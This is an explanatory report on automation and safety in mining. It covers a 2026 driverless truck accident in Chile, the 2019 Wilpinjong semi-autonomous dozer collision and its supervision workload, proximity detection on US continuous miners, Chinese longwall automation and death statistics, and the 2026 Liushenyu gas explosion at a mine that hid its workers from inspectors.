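At about 7.15 on the morning of 12 November 2026, a driverless truck left the road at Minera Centinela, a copper mine in northern Chile, and went over a drop. Diario El Zonda reported that Sernageomin, the Chilean mining regulator, had confirmed that the accident happened and that nobody was injured. According to early reports, the truck, Caterpillar number 207, had lost its communication link before it fell. Bejarano (2026), in *Camión autónomo se desbarranca en Minera Centinela tras perder comunicación durante operación*, reported the same day that the company had closed off the area and begun an on-site assessment.

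Diario Huarpe's *Camión autónomo cayó en una mina de Chile tras perder señal* makes clear that nobody had established that the lost link caused the fall. But it also repeats an explanation from Redimin, a trade website, that the remote operator lost the ability to steer or apply the emergency brakes, so the truck went off course. That would make sense for a teleoperated machine, but a driverless haul truck normally steers itself, and losing the link should have triggered a stop.

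The truck may have been working in a newly automated part of the mine. International Mining reports that the driverless trucks in Centinela's Esperanza Sur pit are Komatsus, so a Caterpillar might have been working in the Encuentro Sulfuros pit. The company began commissioning six driverless trucks there in February 2026 and aimed to reach 26 that year. Early press accounts do not name the pit, and a new system would not by itself explain the fall.

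Chile has had other recent accidents with little public explanation. In August 2025 the union at BHP's Escondida mine said that a driverless truck had hit a shovel, a week after another had overturned. Reuters' *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* (2025) noted that the union reported no injuries and often criticises BHP.

At Centinela, investigators will need to find out whether truck 207 detected the loss of its link, when it began to brake and how much grip it had. If it never began to brake, the fault may lie in its software or its brakes. If it braked and slid over the edge, the loss-of-link stop may have worked as programmed in a place where stopping suddenly was dangerous. The truck may also have already been leaving the road when the link failed, or the two events may be unrelated.

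## One operator and three working dozers: the 2019 Wilpinjong collision

On 27 May 2019, at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales, a bulldozer with nobody on board reversed into an excavator with a driver in its cab. The driver was unhurt. The dozer was doing its assigned work and, unlike the truck at Centinela, had not lost its link or left its route. Its remote supervisor was dealing with a fault on another dozer at the time. The state's mining regulator published an unusually full account of what the supervisor could and could not see.

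### How one person ran the dozers

At Wilpinjong, dozers uncover the coal by pushing the rock above it across a wide bench, then reversing and pushing again. According to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019), the working area that day measured about 300 by 135 metres and contained 30 strips, called slots. If the slots lay side by side along the longer edge, each was about 10 metres wide.

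The mine's owner, Peabody Energy, started with one semi-autonomous Caterpillar dozer in 2015, expanded to three in 2017 and added a fourth in 2018. On the day of the collision, three were working and the fourth was in maintenance. One operator controlled the working dozers from a trailer at the mine, using a desk that reproduced the controls of a dozer cab.

The operator assigned a dozer to a slot, planned its pushes and drove the first one by teleoperation so that the system could record the terrain. The dozer then went back and forth in that slot in semi-autonomous mode until it had finished the job or made twelve passes without intervention. After twelve passes, it waited for the operator to reconnect. It also stopped and waited if it failed to move as expected.

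Each dozer had one camera facing backwards and three facing forwards. The operator's main screen showed all four pictures from the selected dozer, and a side panel showed two small pictures from each of the others.

Two digital boundaries surrounded the area. The outer one was part of Leica's vehicle-tracking system, which sounded an alarm when a vehicle carrying a Leica unit crossed the boundary but could not stop the vehicle. The inner one was part of Caterpillar's system, which stopped any semi-autonomous dozer from leaving.

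Neither boundary separated the dozers from a manned machine already inside. The area was not a true exclusion zone, because a manned excavator had to clear loose rock from the back of the bench, where the dozers reversed before each push. The excavator usually worked in one half while the dozers worked in the other, and then they swapped. A site rule barred manned machines from active slots, and the excavator built a bank of earth behind the slots to mark where the dozers were working.

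The regulator describes only programmed automation: satellite positioning, fixed boundaries and written rules for stopping. The dozers could avoid machines that reported their positions, but the regulator mentions no system that could recognise an excavator by sight.

### How the excavator came to be in slot 16

At the start of the shift, the excavator driver saw a bank of earth between slot 16 and the highwall, the rock face at the back of the bench. He began in the northern half, pulling loose rock off the face and adding it to the bank. At about 10.30 a supervisor inspecting the area sent him up to build another bank along the top of the highwall. That job left more loose rock on the face, which he would clear in the afternoon.

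After his meal break he discussed the rest of the shift with the two people running the dozers, a trainee and the experienced operator teaching the trainee. He said he would clear the loose rock and then move to the southern area. Nobody mentioned where each dozer was, and he believed they had all gone south during his break. Two were in the southern section, but dozer DZ2003 was still working in slot 16.

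He started again at 1.30, moving north to south, towards the dozers. Heaped rock along the back of the bench blocked his view of them. The bank that should have warned him ended just before slot 16, and his excavator faced the wall, away from the slot.

The trainee was watching dozer DZ2002 when another dozer, DZ2010, stopped pushing. The trainee switched to DZ2010 and began looking for the fault. Meanwhile DZ2003 finished a push and began to reverse at about 7 kilometres an hour, according to the NSW Resources Regulator's preliminary release, *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and manned excavator* (2019). At about 1.40 the excavator passed the end of the bank and DZ2003 hit it from behind.

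The first contact pushed the 120-tonne excavator about 1.5 metres sideways into the foot of the highwall. The dozer kept reversing and hit it several more times before its tracks lost their grip. After the tracks had slipped for five seconds, the control system registered a fault and stopped the dozer, about 14 seconds after first contact. The excavator driver had tried to radio the desk, his only way of stopping the dozer, but he was on the wrong channel and other people were talking. By the time he got through, the dozer had stopped. The collision had also broken the excavator's ladder, so he could not climb down safely until someone had driven the dozer away by hand.

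The dozer kept pushing because it was programmed to reach a set of satellite coordinates at the back of the slot, and the excavator was in the way. It received no signal from the excavator, so no rule about other vehicles applied. The first rule that applied was the one about slipping tracks. Resistance alone did not count as a fault, presumably because dozers routinely push against heavy resistance. But a dozer should meet very little resistance in reverse, and a rule to stop it when it met unexpected resistance might have ended the collision sooner.

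A driver in the dozer's cab would almost certainly have stopped at the first jolt. Taking that driver out of the cab kept one person out of danger but left the excavator driver without someone who could have protected him. His excavator added to the risk because it was smaller than the models Peabody had previously used, which the company considered less efficient. Investigators noticed only after the collision that the smaller excavator's cab was about level with the ripper box, the heavy assembly on the back of the dozer.

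### What the person at the desk could have known

The supervisor had some chance of seeing the danger in the small pictures in the side panel. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reproduce the screens from just before the impact and argue that the supervisor had the information but not in a form that helped. They call it "entirely understandable" that someone finding a fault on one dozer missed a collision developing on another.

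The timing supports them. A dozer reversing at 7 kilometres an hour covers 58 metres in 30 seconds, so a supervisor who checked each dozer's pictures twice a minute could easily have looked just before the excavator entered the slot and not again until after the impact. To reliably spot the excavator in time, the supervisor would have had to watch one dozer almost continuously, which is impossible while running three.

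The mine had regional cameras that overlooked the whole area, but staff had not reset and used them as its procedures required. The pictures also shared a screen with the Leica system. The excavator spent about ten minutes working its way south, so someone with a clear overhead picture might have seen the problem well before the dozer began its last reverse run. The trainee or the trainer could also have told the driver after his break that DZ2003 was in slot 16.

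However, closer attention to the digital map would not have revealed the excavator, because the ground it occupied looked the same as empty ground. The excavator did not carry Caterpillar's positioning system, and a damaged sensor on its boom had disabled its Leica unit. The production supervisor and the mine examiner who had inspected the area that morning had not reported a gap in the earth bank, so nobody at the desk had reason to suspect one.

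The NSW Resources Regulator does not list failing to watch DZ2003's pictures among the causes. That seems right, because the mine could not reasonably rely on a supervisor noticing a small picture at the right moment. The staff should still have used the regional cameras and discussed where the dozers were.

### Was three too many?

The machines-per-supervisor formula uses neglect time and intervention time. The regulator reports neither, so all the values below are assumptions. The twelve-pass limit does cap neglect time. If a pass takes two minutes, a dozer can run for at most 24 minutes before it needs the operator.

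| Assumed conditions | Neglect time | Intervention time | Dozers per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dozer completes twelve passes undisturbed | 24 minutes | 4 minutes | 7 |
| Each stops after four passes | 8 minutes | 4 minutes | 3 |
| Each stops after two passes | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 |

In the first case, three dozers would occupy the operator for only 43 per cent of the time, and Peabody could reasonably have concluded that one person had plenty of time to spare. The investigation found an unusually high number of remote-control movements that day, at least five between 6.30 and 1.30, but five in seven hours, or one every 84 minutes, would barely change the formula's result.

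The collision happened during what the formula counts as neglect time. DZ2003 was working well and needed nothing from the operator, whose attention was drawn away by a single fault on DZ2010. Even without a fault, an operator who divides the main screen equally between three dozers has each one in the side panel two-thirds of the time, or three-quarters of the time with four dozers.

When Peabody assessed the risks of running several dozers, it did not consider whether more machines, moving more often, needed extra controls. When the mine had one semi-autonomous dozer, the operator could keep its pictures on the main screen the whole time. With more dozers, the mine needed another way to detect a person in the wrong slot, but it still relied on the earth bank, the rules and the radio.

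### How the regulator treated responsibility

A preliminary assessment found no material breach of work health and safety law. The regulator then opened a causal investigation, which seeks the causes of an incident rather than evidence for a prosecution. The team included representatives of the regulator, Peabody and its workers, and it built on an analysis the mine had begun with an independent facilitator.

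The NSW Resources Regulator's *Causal Investigation Policy* (2017, updated 2024) rules out using material from a causal investigation in criminal or civil proceedings or to discipline staff, as far as the law allows. If reckless conduct or false information emerges, the regulator can start a separate compliance investigation, but with different people and without the earlier evidence.

This arrangement encourages people to speak openly, and the regulator published a detailed report just over four months after the collision. But it left an important legal question unanswered. Peabody's risk assessment had identified collision avoidance as a possible control, but the mine had judged it not reasonably practicable. Australian safety law requires businesses to protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", so what Peabody had to do depended largely on whether that judgement was right.

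After the collision Peabody installed the kind of equipment it had earlier rejected, as the Newcastle Herald's *Reversing unmanned dozer and blind manned excavator in Wilpinjong coal mine crash* pointed out. This suggests that the earlier judgement was mistaken but does not prove it, because better or cheaper equipment may have become available in the meantime. The regulator's report gives no costs. It says that mines considering an additional control should ask "why not?" instead of why they should add it. A court could have decided whether Peabody's reasons for rejecting the equipment were good enough, but a causal investigation could only establish what followed from them.

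### Do the fixes close the gap?

The excavator now shares its position with the dozers through satellite positioning. The system gives a warning when a dozer comes within 25 metres of the excavator's centre of rotation and stops the dozer at 20 metres. It also stops a dozer if the excavator enters that dozer's active slot, as it did in May 2019.

At 7 kilometres an hour, a dozer covers the five metres between the warning and the stop in 2.6 seconds. A supervisor attending to another machine would have little chance to react, so the automatic stop provides the protection. With a one-second response and the same assumed braking as in the haul-truck example, the dozer would need about three metres to stop, so twenty metres should be ample, even allowing for the length of the machines.

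Workers also have a device that stops every semi-autonomous dozer within 400 metres. The working area was about 329 metres from corner to corner, so a worker with the device could have stopped all the dozers from anywhere in it. Mining Monthly's *Wilpinjong introduces measures after semi autonomous equipment collision* reports that excavator drivers have the stop system in their cabs and that anyone entering on foot must carry a device. The system would probably have spared the driver most of the repeated impacts in 2019, because he tried to call for a stop as soon as the dozer hit him.

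The override is harder to assess. A dozer that has stopped at the 20-metre boundary has to be moved away, so the operator can suspend the automatic stop for 30 seconds. At 7 kilometres an hour, a dozer could cover the 20 metres to the excavator in about ten seconds, and could travel 58 metres before the override expired. During those 30 seconds the excavator driver's safety again depends on the remote operator, who is presumably driving that dozer, which is much safer than being busy with another, but may have only one rear camera. Limiting the override to movement away from the excavator, or to a crawl, would reduce the danger, but the regulator mentions no such limit. At 1 kilometre an hour, the dozer could travel only about 8 metres in 30 seconds.

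A more serious weakness is that the system protects only people in machines with working equipment. In 2019 the excavator stayed in use with a broken Leica unit. The mine has added the new systems to its pre-operation checklist, which should catch a unit that is already broken, but the regulator does not say what the dozers do if a unit fails during a shift. If the dozers keep working, the excavator disappears from the map, as it did in 2019. They should stop whenever they lose the signal from a manned machine known to be in the area, just as they should when they lose their own link.

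It is also unclear how many machines have the equipment. The regulator's report describes its installation on the excavator involved in the collision, while Mining Monthly quotes the chief inspector of mines, Garvin Burns, as saying it went onto all machinery. For people on foot, the published accounts describe only the portable device, which helps if the person sees the dozer coming.

With the electronic systems in place, the mine no longer uses earth banks between the excavator and the dozers. There is good reason for this, since frequent dozer movements had made the bank unreliable and an automatic stop is a stronger control. But the bank did not depend on satellites or on a unit in the excavator, and the regulator had asked mines in its preliminary release to review whether they had a suitable physical barrier wherever they needed to separate manned and automated machines. The remaining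 measures are useful but depend on people following them. Manned machines must keep at least two slots away from an active slot (roughly 20 metres if the slots are 10 metres wide), the overhead camera has a dedicated screen, and drivers must talk to the dozer operator at a set point on the access ramp.

### Supervising several dozers since 2019

The NSW Resources Regulator's guideline *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) refers mines to the Wilpinjong investigation and warns against expanding the use of autonomous machines without reassessing the risks. It does not limit how many machines one person may supervise. *NSW worker-protection guideline*, by the law firm MinterEllison, notes that the regulator issued its guideline without using a specific legislative power, whereas Western Australia's code of practice is admissible in court.

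The NSW Resources Regulator has since become more definite about engineering controls. Its *Principal hazard* (2025) lists five critical controls that its assessment program focuses on to prevent collisions between autonomous and manned equipment. One is proximity detection and collision avoidance, which Peabody once considered impracticable. None of the five directly addresses the supervisor's workload.

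Mining companies have settled on similar numbers to Wilpinjong's. The contractor Thiess says that one operator can run up to four semi-autonomous dozers at the Lake Vermont mine in Queensland, and the company has run six from two adjacent desks. If each desk has an operator, that is three dozers per operator, the same as at Wilpinjong on the day of the collision. The Northparkes loader crews also preferred three machines each. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that operators needed extensive training, starting with two dozers and gradually working up to four.

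Thiess also reports no autonomy-related injuries since its pilot began in early 2020. This record has the same weakness as Komatsu's for haul trucks, because it omits how many hours people spent near the dozers. The dozers run for 22 to 23 hours a day, so supervisors also have to stay alert through the night.

The desk can also be much further away. Caterpillar's *Semi Autonomous Dozer* announced that Thiess staff would run several of the Lake Vermont dozers from an exhibition stand at the 2023 World Mining Congress. At Wilpinjong, people at the same mine planned the afternoon together without establishing where three dozers were. An off-site supervisor has fewer chances to learn such things informally, and Burgess-Limerick and colleagues say that moving haul-truck controllers away from mines has made it harder for controllers and field staff to maintain a shared understanding of the situation.

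There is still little direct evidence on how well people supervise several dozers. The University of Queensland tested ways to identify risks in how people interact with automated mining systems, but the NSW Resources Regulator's *New report explores automation risk in mining* lists case studies only of haul trucks, underground longwall mining and processing plants.

Haul-truck control rooms give some idea of what happens when one person oversees more machines. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote a controller who said that one person looked after about 25 trucks on average, and cite observations of controllers going up to six hours without a break. Companies had also given controllers extra tasks, such as writing reports on events that the fleet system could already record. Field staff could not tell whether a controller was already talking to someone else by radio, by telephone or in person,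 and the excavator driver at Wilpinjong had the same difficulty when he called for a stop.

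## Underground coal mining by remote control in the United States and China

In American underground coal mines, remote control has put operators in danger from the machines they steer themselves, whereas the excavator driver at Wilpinjong was in danger from a machine that somebody else controlled. Mines moved operators out of the cab of the continuous mining machine, which cuts tunnels through a coal seam, and left them on foot beside it. Chinese mines have moved operators of the longwall shearer, which slices coal from one long wall, farther away, to a control room in a nearby tunnel or on the surface. Both countries use both kinds of machine, so this section compares two ways of working more than two national industries.

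Moving an operator fifty metres back from a coal-cutting machine protects the operator from hazards that exist only near it, such as the cutting drum and the loose roof above. The distance may do little against hazards that can kill people much farther away, above all gas explosions.

### Beside the continuous mining machine

A continuous mining machine is a long, low electric vehicle with a rotating drum at the front that cuts coal from the face, the exposed end of the tunnel. A conveyor carries the coal along the machine to a shuttle car behind it. After each cut, the machine backs out and a crew bolts the newly exposed roof to hold it up.

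When operators rode on the machine, they had to stop cutting before their seats passed under unbolted roof. With a remote control box, they could stand under bolted roof while the machine worked ahead under unbolted roof. This reduced their exposure to roof falls and increased production, because the mine could make a deeper cut before stopping to bolt.

But to steer the cut, the operator still has to watch the drum against the roof and floor, the shuttle car, the machine's trailing power cable and anyone else nearby. The tunnel is dark and dusty, and the machine fills much of it. The best view is often from alongside, between the machine and the coal wall, in the area that American miners call the red zone. An operator who turns to face the machine also sees its left and right reversed, which makes a wrong command more likely. Machines have crushed their operators against the wall, most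 often while the operators were moving or repositioning the machine.

The tail of a turning machine is especially dangerous because it swings faster than the machine appears to move. Its sideways speed is

speed = turning rate × distance from the pivot.

Suppose the machine turns at five degrees (0.087 radians) a second, and its tail is six metres from the pivot. The tail then moves at about half a metre a second, so an operator standing half a metre away has about one second to notice, decide and release the control.

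A driver in a cab moves with the machine and cannot be caught between it and the wall. Line-of-sight control therefore reduced operators' exposure to roof falls but added the risk of being pinned by the machine.

### How proximity detection works, and what the 2015 rule required

The American approach was to keep the operator where the view was good and make the machine stop if anyone came too close. In the usual design, generators on the machine surround it with a magnetic field, and each miner wears a small unit that measures the field's strength. The field is stronger closer to the machine, so the system can use the reading to estimate the miner's distance. It gives a warning when the miner is in an outer zone and stops the machine's movement when the miner is in an inner one. The system is programmed automation, and an engineer sets its thresholds.

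At distances that are large compared with the generator, the field weakens roughly with the cube of distance:

field strength ∝ 1 ÷ distance³.

The field weakens steeply with distance, so a small error in the reading changes the estimated distance very little. If the unit reads 10 per cent too low, it places a miner who is 2 metres away at about 2.07 metres. But steel and electric cables can distort the field much more. If they halve the reading, the system places the same miner at 2.5 metres and may let the machine keep moving.

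In 2015 the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration required such systems, in stages, on most continuous mining machines in underground coal mines. The system must stop a machine that is travelling or repositioning before it touches a miner, and must warn both the miner and those around the machine. If a part of the system mounted on the machine fails, the machine must not move, except out of an unsafe place so that it can be repaired.

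That last requirement covers what a machine does when its protective equipment breaks during a shift, which the published accounts of Wilpinjong don't explain. It does not cover a miner who isn't wearing a unit, because the machine cannot detect that person. The rule also doesn't improve the operator's view. A stop zone that pushes the operator back may even make the cut harder to see, which gives operators a reason to resent it.

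The number of lives the rule has saved is hard to establish. American coal production and employment were falling while mines fitted the equipment, so deaths would probably have fallen anyway. As with haul trucks, a fair test would have to measure injuries per hour worked near the machines. It would also have to include injuries from moving equipment the rule does not cover, such as shuttle cars.

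Chinese mines use proximity detection too. The company newspaper 西山煤电 (2025) describes a remote-controlled machine, 1.3 metres wide, that clears loose coal from tunnels at the Tunlan mine in Shanxi province. It measures the distance to its operator by ultra-wideband radio, and sounds an alarm and stops if the operator gets too close. One person now does a job that used to take six or seven with shovels. That person still works in the tunnel, in much the same position as the American operator, although this machine is far less dangerous than one that cuts the face.

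### How a shearer repeats its path

A longwall face can be hundreds of metres long. A cutting machine called a shearer travels along it, taking a slice from the seam, and a conveyor carries the coal away. A row of hydraulic supports holds up the roof over the machine. After the shearer passes, each support lowers slightly, moves forward and is braced against the roof again, and the roof behind the supports collapses. Traditionally, workers walked along the face under the supports, adjusting the shearer and moving the supports by hand.

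In memory cutting, an operator first drives the shearer along the face manually, raising and lowering the drum to follow the seam. The control system records the drum's height at each position. On later passes, the shearer repeats these heights automatically, and the supports follow in a programmed sequence. An operator watches by video and corrects the drum when it cuts into the roof or floor. The system can use the corrected path for the next pass.

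The shearer plays back a recording while an operator watches and makes the judgements, so none of this needs machine learning, despite the name. Much as with the semi-autonomous loader, the operator supervises for most of the pass and drives the machine through the awkward parts.

The recording goes out of date because each slice exposes a slightly different seam. If the seam rises five centimetres for every metre the face advances, and each slice is 0.8 metres deep, the recorded path is 4 centimetres too low on the next pass and 12 centimetres too low after three. In a seam one metre thick, that is 12 percent of its height. Memory cutting therefore suits thick, level, regular seams. It fails completely at a fault, where the rock has broken and shifted, because the seam suddenly continues at another height.

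How often people must step in varies. *郭屯煤矿智能化工作面建设与应用* reports that the shearer at the Guotun mine in Shandong reached an automatic cutting rate of 89.3 per cent, with remote intervention as the back-up. If that rate is the share of distance cut automatically, an operator on a 200-metre face would control about 21 metres of each pass.

Newer systems plan the cut in advance. Engineers combine data from boreholes, surveys and tunnel measurements into a three-dimensional model of the seam, which software uses to calculate the shearer's path. Science and Technology Daily's *Intelligent Mining of Super Thin Coal Seams* (2026) describes such a system from Heilongjiang University of Science and Technology, for seams less than 1.3 metres thick, with a model accurate to 0.1 metres. To build the model, technicians crawled through spaces 0.7 to 1 metre high carrying instruments. Remote cutting therefore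 first required people to enter some of the most cramped parts of the mine, although a survey takes much less time than years of production.

Delay matters less here than it did for the Longshou locomotives, because a shearer moving at ten metres a minute travels only 5 centimetres during a 0.3-second delay. *十年“智变”赋能百年矿区“质变”* (高 and 崔, 2026), an admiring account of the Longmay mining group, reports a claim by the Chengshan mine's chief engineer that the response time for control commands over its private 5G network is below 20 milliseconds. If the video arrives as quickly, the operator's main difficulty is probably seeing the boundary between coal and rock through dust and water spray.

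### Where the remaining people are

On the first memory-cutting faces, the number of people on a cutting shift fell from between 30 and 50 to between five and seven, a reduction of 77 to 90 per cent. The control centre for these faces was typically in the intake airway, the tunnel that brings fresh air to the face. People there are much safer from falling rock, dust and machinery than people at the face, but they are still underground, where an explosion can reach them.

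Other reports count workers in different ways. At the Jinxinda mine in Shanxi, automation cut the crew of a thin-seam face from eight to four per shift, 西山煤电 (2022) reported. *薄煤层综采工作面智能化关键技术与应用* (宋, 赵 and 曹, 2024) reports that control from the surface removed the last three people from another thin-seam face during production. *Smart technology makes coal mining safer and more efficient in Shanxi* (Zhu and Chen, 2025) reports that Tashan, a very large Shanxi mine, has 108 fewer workers because smart systems and inspection robots took over several kinds of job.

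| Source | Before | After | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology Daily | About 20 | 5 or 6 | Workers mining an extremely thin seam |
| 西山煤电 | 8 | 4 | Workers per shift at a thin-seam face |
| 宋 and colleagues | 3 | 0 | People inside the face during production |
| 西山煤电 | 6 or 7 | 1 | Workers clearing coal from a tunnel |
| Zhu and Chen | Not given | 108 fewer | Workers across a whole mine |

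The fall from three people to none applies only "during production". Chinese mines commonly divide the day into three shifts and use most of one for maintenance. In a hypothetical example, three people work at the face for 16 hours of production, and 20 people maintain it for eight hours. That makes 48 + 160 = 208 person-hours a day. Emptying the face during production removes 48 of them, or 23 per cent. Risk probably falls by more than that, because the machinery is running and the roof is moving while the shearer cuts, but some risk remains.

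Equipment makers also plan for people near the shearer. *锦界煤矿智能化综采工作面关键技术研究与应用* (杨, 高 and 唐, 2024) describes cameras at the Jinjie mine that follow the shearer and a system that detects people approaching it. The detection system would be unnecessary if the face were always empty.

Crew figures also omit the workers who drive the tunnels around a longwall, drain gas from the coal and install the supports before mining starts. According to 高 and 崔, Longmay has equipped 189 coal faces but only 86 tunnelling sites with what it calls intelligent systems. This comparison is only suggestive, because mines may need different numbers of each, but much of the dangerous manual work remains in tunnelling.

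### Counting intelligent mines

China had 1,066 intelligent coal mines by the end of 2025, accounting for more than 65 per cent of production capacity, according to industry association figures reported by 冀 (2026) in *解码中国煤炭产业智能化转型新逻辑*. In August 2026 the government set a target of 75 per cent by 2030. Shanxi had 298 such mines by September 2025, which made up 65.5 per cent of the capacity of its operating mines, and it aimed to bring the rest to a basic standard by 2027.

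The share of capacity overstates how much of the mining has changed, because large mines count for more and one automated face can produce a large part of a mine's coal. For example, Longmay aims for at least 65 per cent of its capacity to be intelligent in 2026, but only 50 per cent of its working faces.

Certification also doesn't mean that a mine's intelligent systems work every day. The emergency management department (新疆维吾尔自治区应急管理厅) of Xinjiang, a large coal-producing region in the north-west, drafted a notice on getting intelligent mines to run routinely, *关于进一步加强煤矿智能化建设和推进智能化煤矿常态化运行的通知（征求意见稿）*. In it, officials admit that key systems are immature, connect poorly with one another and are awkward to use. They also warn companies against building systems for show or to satisfy inspectors, which suggests that some companies have done so.

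A mine can also be called "intelligent" without using machine learning, because it has memory cutting, automatic supports or remotely started pumps. *新一代智能煤矿人工智能赋能技术研究综述* separates "primary" intelligent mines from a new generation built around AI models for geology, cutting, tunnelling and safety monitoring, and sets out how one might develop into the other. Today's mines do use some machine learning. Longmay has software that looks for people crossing forbidden boundaries in video, and an exhibitor at the 2026 coal trade fair in Yulin showed a system that recognises faulty conveyors by their sound.

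The August plan would change this balance. Global Times (2026) reports that the plan calls for specialised AI models, pilot mines and robots in dangerous jobs, and focuses particularly on disaster-prone mines and those that have had major accidents. Industry observers expect robots to take over tunnelling, inspection, roof support, blasting and rescue first.

Targeting disaster-prone mines for automation makes sense because they have the most exposure to remove, but they are also likely to be the hardest to automate. Faults, steep seams and unstable roofs make a recorded cutting path less useful and require people to return to the face more often. Longmay claims to have automated a seam 0.8 metres high that slopes at more than 40 degrees, which suggests that automation is possible in such conditions. Success in a thick, level seam is weak evidence that it will work there.

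### Do smaller crews mean fewer deaths?

Chinese officials often measure coal safety in deaths per million tonnes. It helps to split total deaths into three parts:

deaths = deaths per hour worked × hours per tonne × tonnes.

Automation directly reduces the hours worked per tonne of coal. At the thin-seam site, monthly output rose from 15,000–20,000 tonnes to 40,000–50,000 tonnes while the workforce fell from about 20 to five or six. Using the midpoints, monthly output per worker rose from 875 tonnes to about 8,200. If shifts stayed the same length, hours per tonne fell by 89 per cent.

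Deaths per tonne would then fall by 89 per cent even if each hour in the mine stayed as dangerous as before. Total hours fell by less, about 72 per cent, because output rose. These reductions would still be a large gain for the workers at that face, but the death rate per tonne can fall without the mine becoming safer for anyone who remains in it.

The mine may even have become more dangerous for the smaller crew that still works in it. Cutting coal faster generally releases gas faster, and an explosion becomes more likely if ventilation and drainage do not keep up.

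The national figures are too coarse to separate these effects. Xinhua's *China reports fewer coal mining accidents, fatalities in 2025* (2025) gives a 6.1 per cent fall in mining deaths from the year before. Serious accidents fell by 6.3 per cent and the deaths they caused by 17.1 per cent, so there were about 11 per cent fewer deaths per serious accident, as one would expect if fewer people were in the danger area. But although the headline refers to coal mining, the percentages cover all mining, and the article doesn't give the counts behind them. With a hypothetical 400 deaths a year, chance alone would commonly change the total by about 7 per cent from one year to the next, and by more if a few large accidents caused many of the deaths.

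The regulator's spokesman, Liu Tao, gave intelligent mines some of the credit, along with better risk assessment, early warning and surveys of hidden hazards. Any of these could have produced the improvement.

The trend has not been steady either. In 2023, after years of investment in automation, an open-pit mine in Inner Mongolia collapsed and killed 53 people, and several major coal mine accidents followed later that year. *《关于防范遏制矿山领域重特大生产安全事故的硬措施》解读*, an official explanation by 淮南市应急管理局 of the safety measures the government then introduced, attributes the accidents to strong demand, high prices and mines producing beyond safe limits. Market pressure seems to have outweighed any contribution automation made to safety that year.

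A gas explosion that killed nine people and injured 15 at the Xieqiao mine in Anhui in March 2024 illustrates why crew size at the face has a limited effect. The official investigation, 国家矿山安全监察局安徽局's *安徽省淮河能源控股集团有限责任公司谢桥煤矿“3·11”较大瓦斯爆炸事故调查报告* (2024), found that the mine had not controlled the gas properly or eliminated sources of ignition while a coal face was crossing a fault. Automation might have reduced the number of people at the face, but a shearer needs the most human help when it crosses a fault.

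In December 2025 an outburst of coal and gas at the Daying mine in Yunnan killed seven people during tunnelling. 联合早报's *云南镇雄煤矿事故调查结果* (2026) reports that investigators concluded the mine had kept tunnelling despite seeing signs of danger, without treating the seam as prone to outbursts. The authorities recommended action against 40 people and ordered the mine to stop production and install smart systems. Remote tunnelling could save lives in another outburst, but it would not make managers act on warning signs.

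Smaller face crews have probably prevented some deaths from roof falls and machinery in China, because fewer people are exposed. The public figures do not show how many, and they contain no good evidence that automation has made gas explosions rarer. To measure either effect, researchers would need the regulator to publish deaths by cause and hours worked for automated and conventional faces in similar seams.

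### The Liushenyu explosion

Gas exploded at the Liushenyu coal mine in Shanxi at 7.29 pm on 22 May 2026. The explosion killed 82 people, injured 128 and left two missing, according to Global Times' *Three local emergency management officials placed under investigation* (2026). It was the deadliest Chinese mining accident since 2009. If we take the figure of 400 deaths from the example above, these 82 deaths would cancel out more than three years of improvement at the 2025 rate.

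The board at the entrance showed 124 people underground, but there were 247. At about 1.30 the next morning, rescuers noticed that some of the people coming out were not on the company's list, according to HK01's *山西煤礦爆炸釀82死 調查揭「陰陽圖紙、通報人數不準」等黑幕* (2026), which relays an inquiry by the state news agency.

The other 123 had gone underground without being recorded, many to work in tunnels the mine was hiding from inspectors. The Straits Times' *Hidden tunnels, fake doors* reports the preliminary findings carried in state media. The mine kept two sets of plans, one accurate and one for officials. Workers built false doors from wire mesh and plastic sacks sprayed with mortar, and when someone outside warned them of an inspection, they shut the doors and smeared them with coal dust. The company hired contract crews for the hidden tunnels and did not give them location trackers. It also avoided installing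 gas monitors, although the authorities had classed the mine as high-gas.

These omissions also hampered the rescue, because teams had neither accurate maps nor the locations of the missing people. One miner told reporters that almost nobody in his crew of 18 wore a tracker and that nobody had required them to.

The published findings do not show whether Liushenyu used memory cutting or controlled its machines remotely. They describe the mine's plans, trackers and monitoring systems, but not how the machines at its coal faces were operated. The mine produced up to 1.2 million tonnes a year, less than a twentieth of Tashan's capacity, and intelligent mines accounted for most of the capacity in its province, but neither fact shows which methods it used. 王 (2026), in *82人遇难2人失联*, says the mine was producing coal while undergoing alterations, but does not specify them.

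An automated face would have only modestly reduced the number of people in the mine. If it had cut a crew of 20 to six, 233 people would still have been underground. Automating tunnelling and transport as well could have removed many more. But the company was paying contract crews by the tonne or by the metre to work in places that officially did not exist. Networked machinery there would have created records that might have exposed the hidden tunnels, unless the company had kept those records separate too, as it already did by running two monitoring systems, one of them for inspectors.

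The authorities had fined the mine in 2025 for hidden workings and penalised it at least five times in five years, but in January 2026 the province still placed it in the second of four safety classes. Safety supervisors whom regulators had posted to the company did not stop the illegal production. The State Council, China's central government, set up an investigation led by the Ministry of Emergency Management, and the team held its first full meeting on 27 May, according to 新京报's *国务院成立山西留神峪煤矿“5·22”特别重大瓦斯爆炸事故调查组* (2026).

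Authorities then investigated officials, first in the county and then at higher levels. Xinhua's *Emergency official under investigation after fatal north China coal mine explosion* (2026) reported that the deputy head of the provincial emergency department was under investigation. In July, two officials from the national mine regulator's Shanxi bureau also came under investigation, according to 新京报's *涉留神峪煤矿事故 国家矿山安全监察局山西局监察执法八处2人被查* (2026). These investigations reflect suspicions and do not establish guilt.

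Liushenyu shows that any safety system that relies on people carrying a device can miss those without one. In the United States, a continuous mining machine cannot detect a miner who isn't wearing a unit, and the dozers at Wilpinjong could not detect the excavator. At Liushenyu, half the workforce was missing from the records, largely because the company wanted it that way. An exposure estimate based on the entry log would have counted only about half the people at risk.

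More software alone would not correct this. At the Yulin trade fair, a mining company demonstrated an AI agent that takes seconds to answer questions such as how many people are underground. If it had drawn on Liushenyu's official records, it would have answered 124. A support worker at the mine said that people went down with a lamp, a helmet and a self-rescuer (an emergency breathing device) but no tracker. With a simpler check, comparing the number of lamps in use with the number of trackers, an unannounced inspector might have found the 123 people missing from the records.

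## Retrieving melted fuel at Fukushima Daiichi

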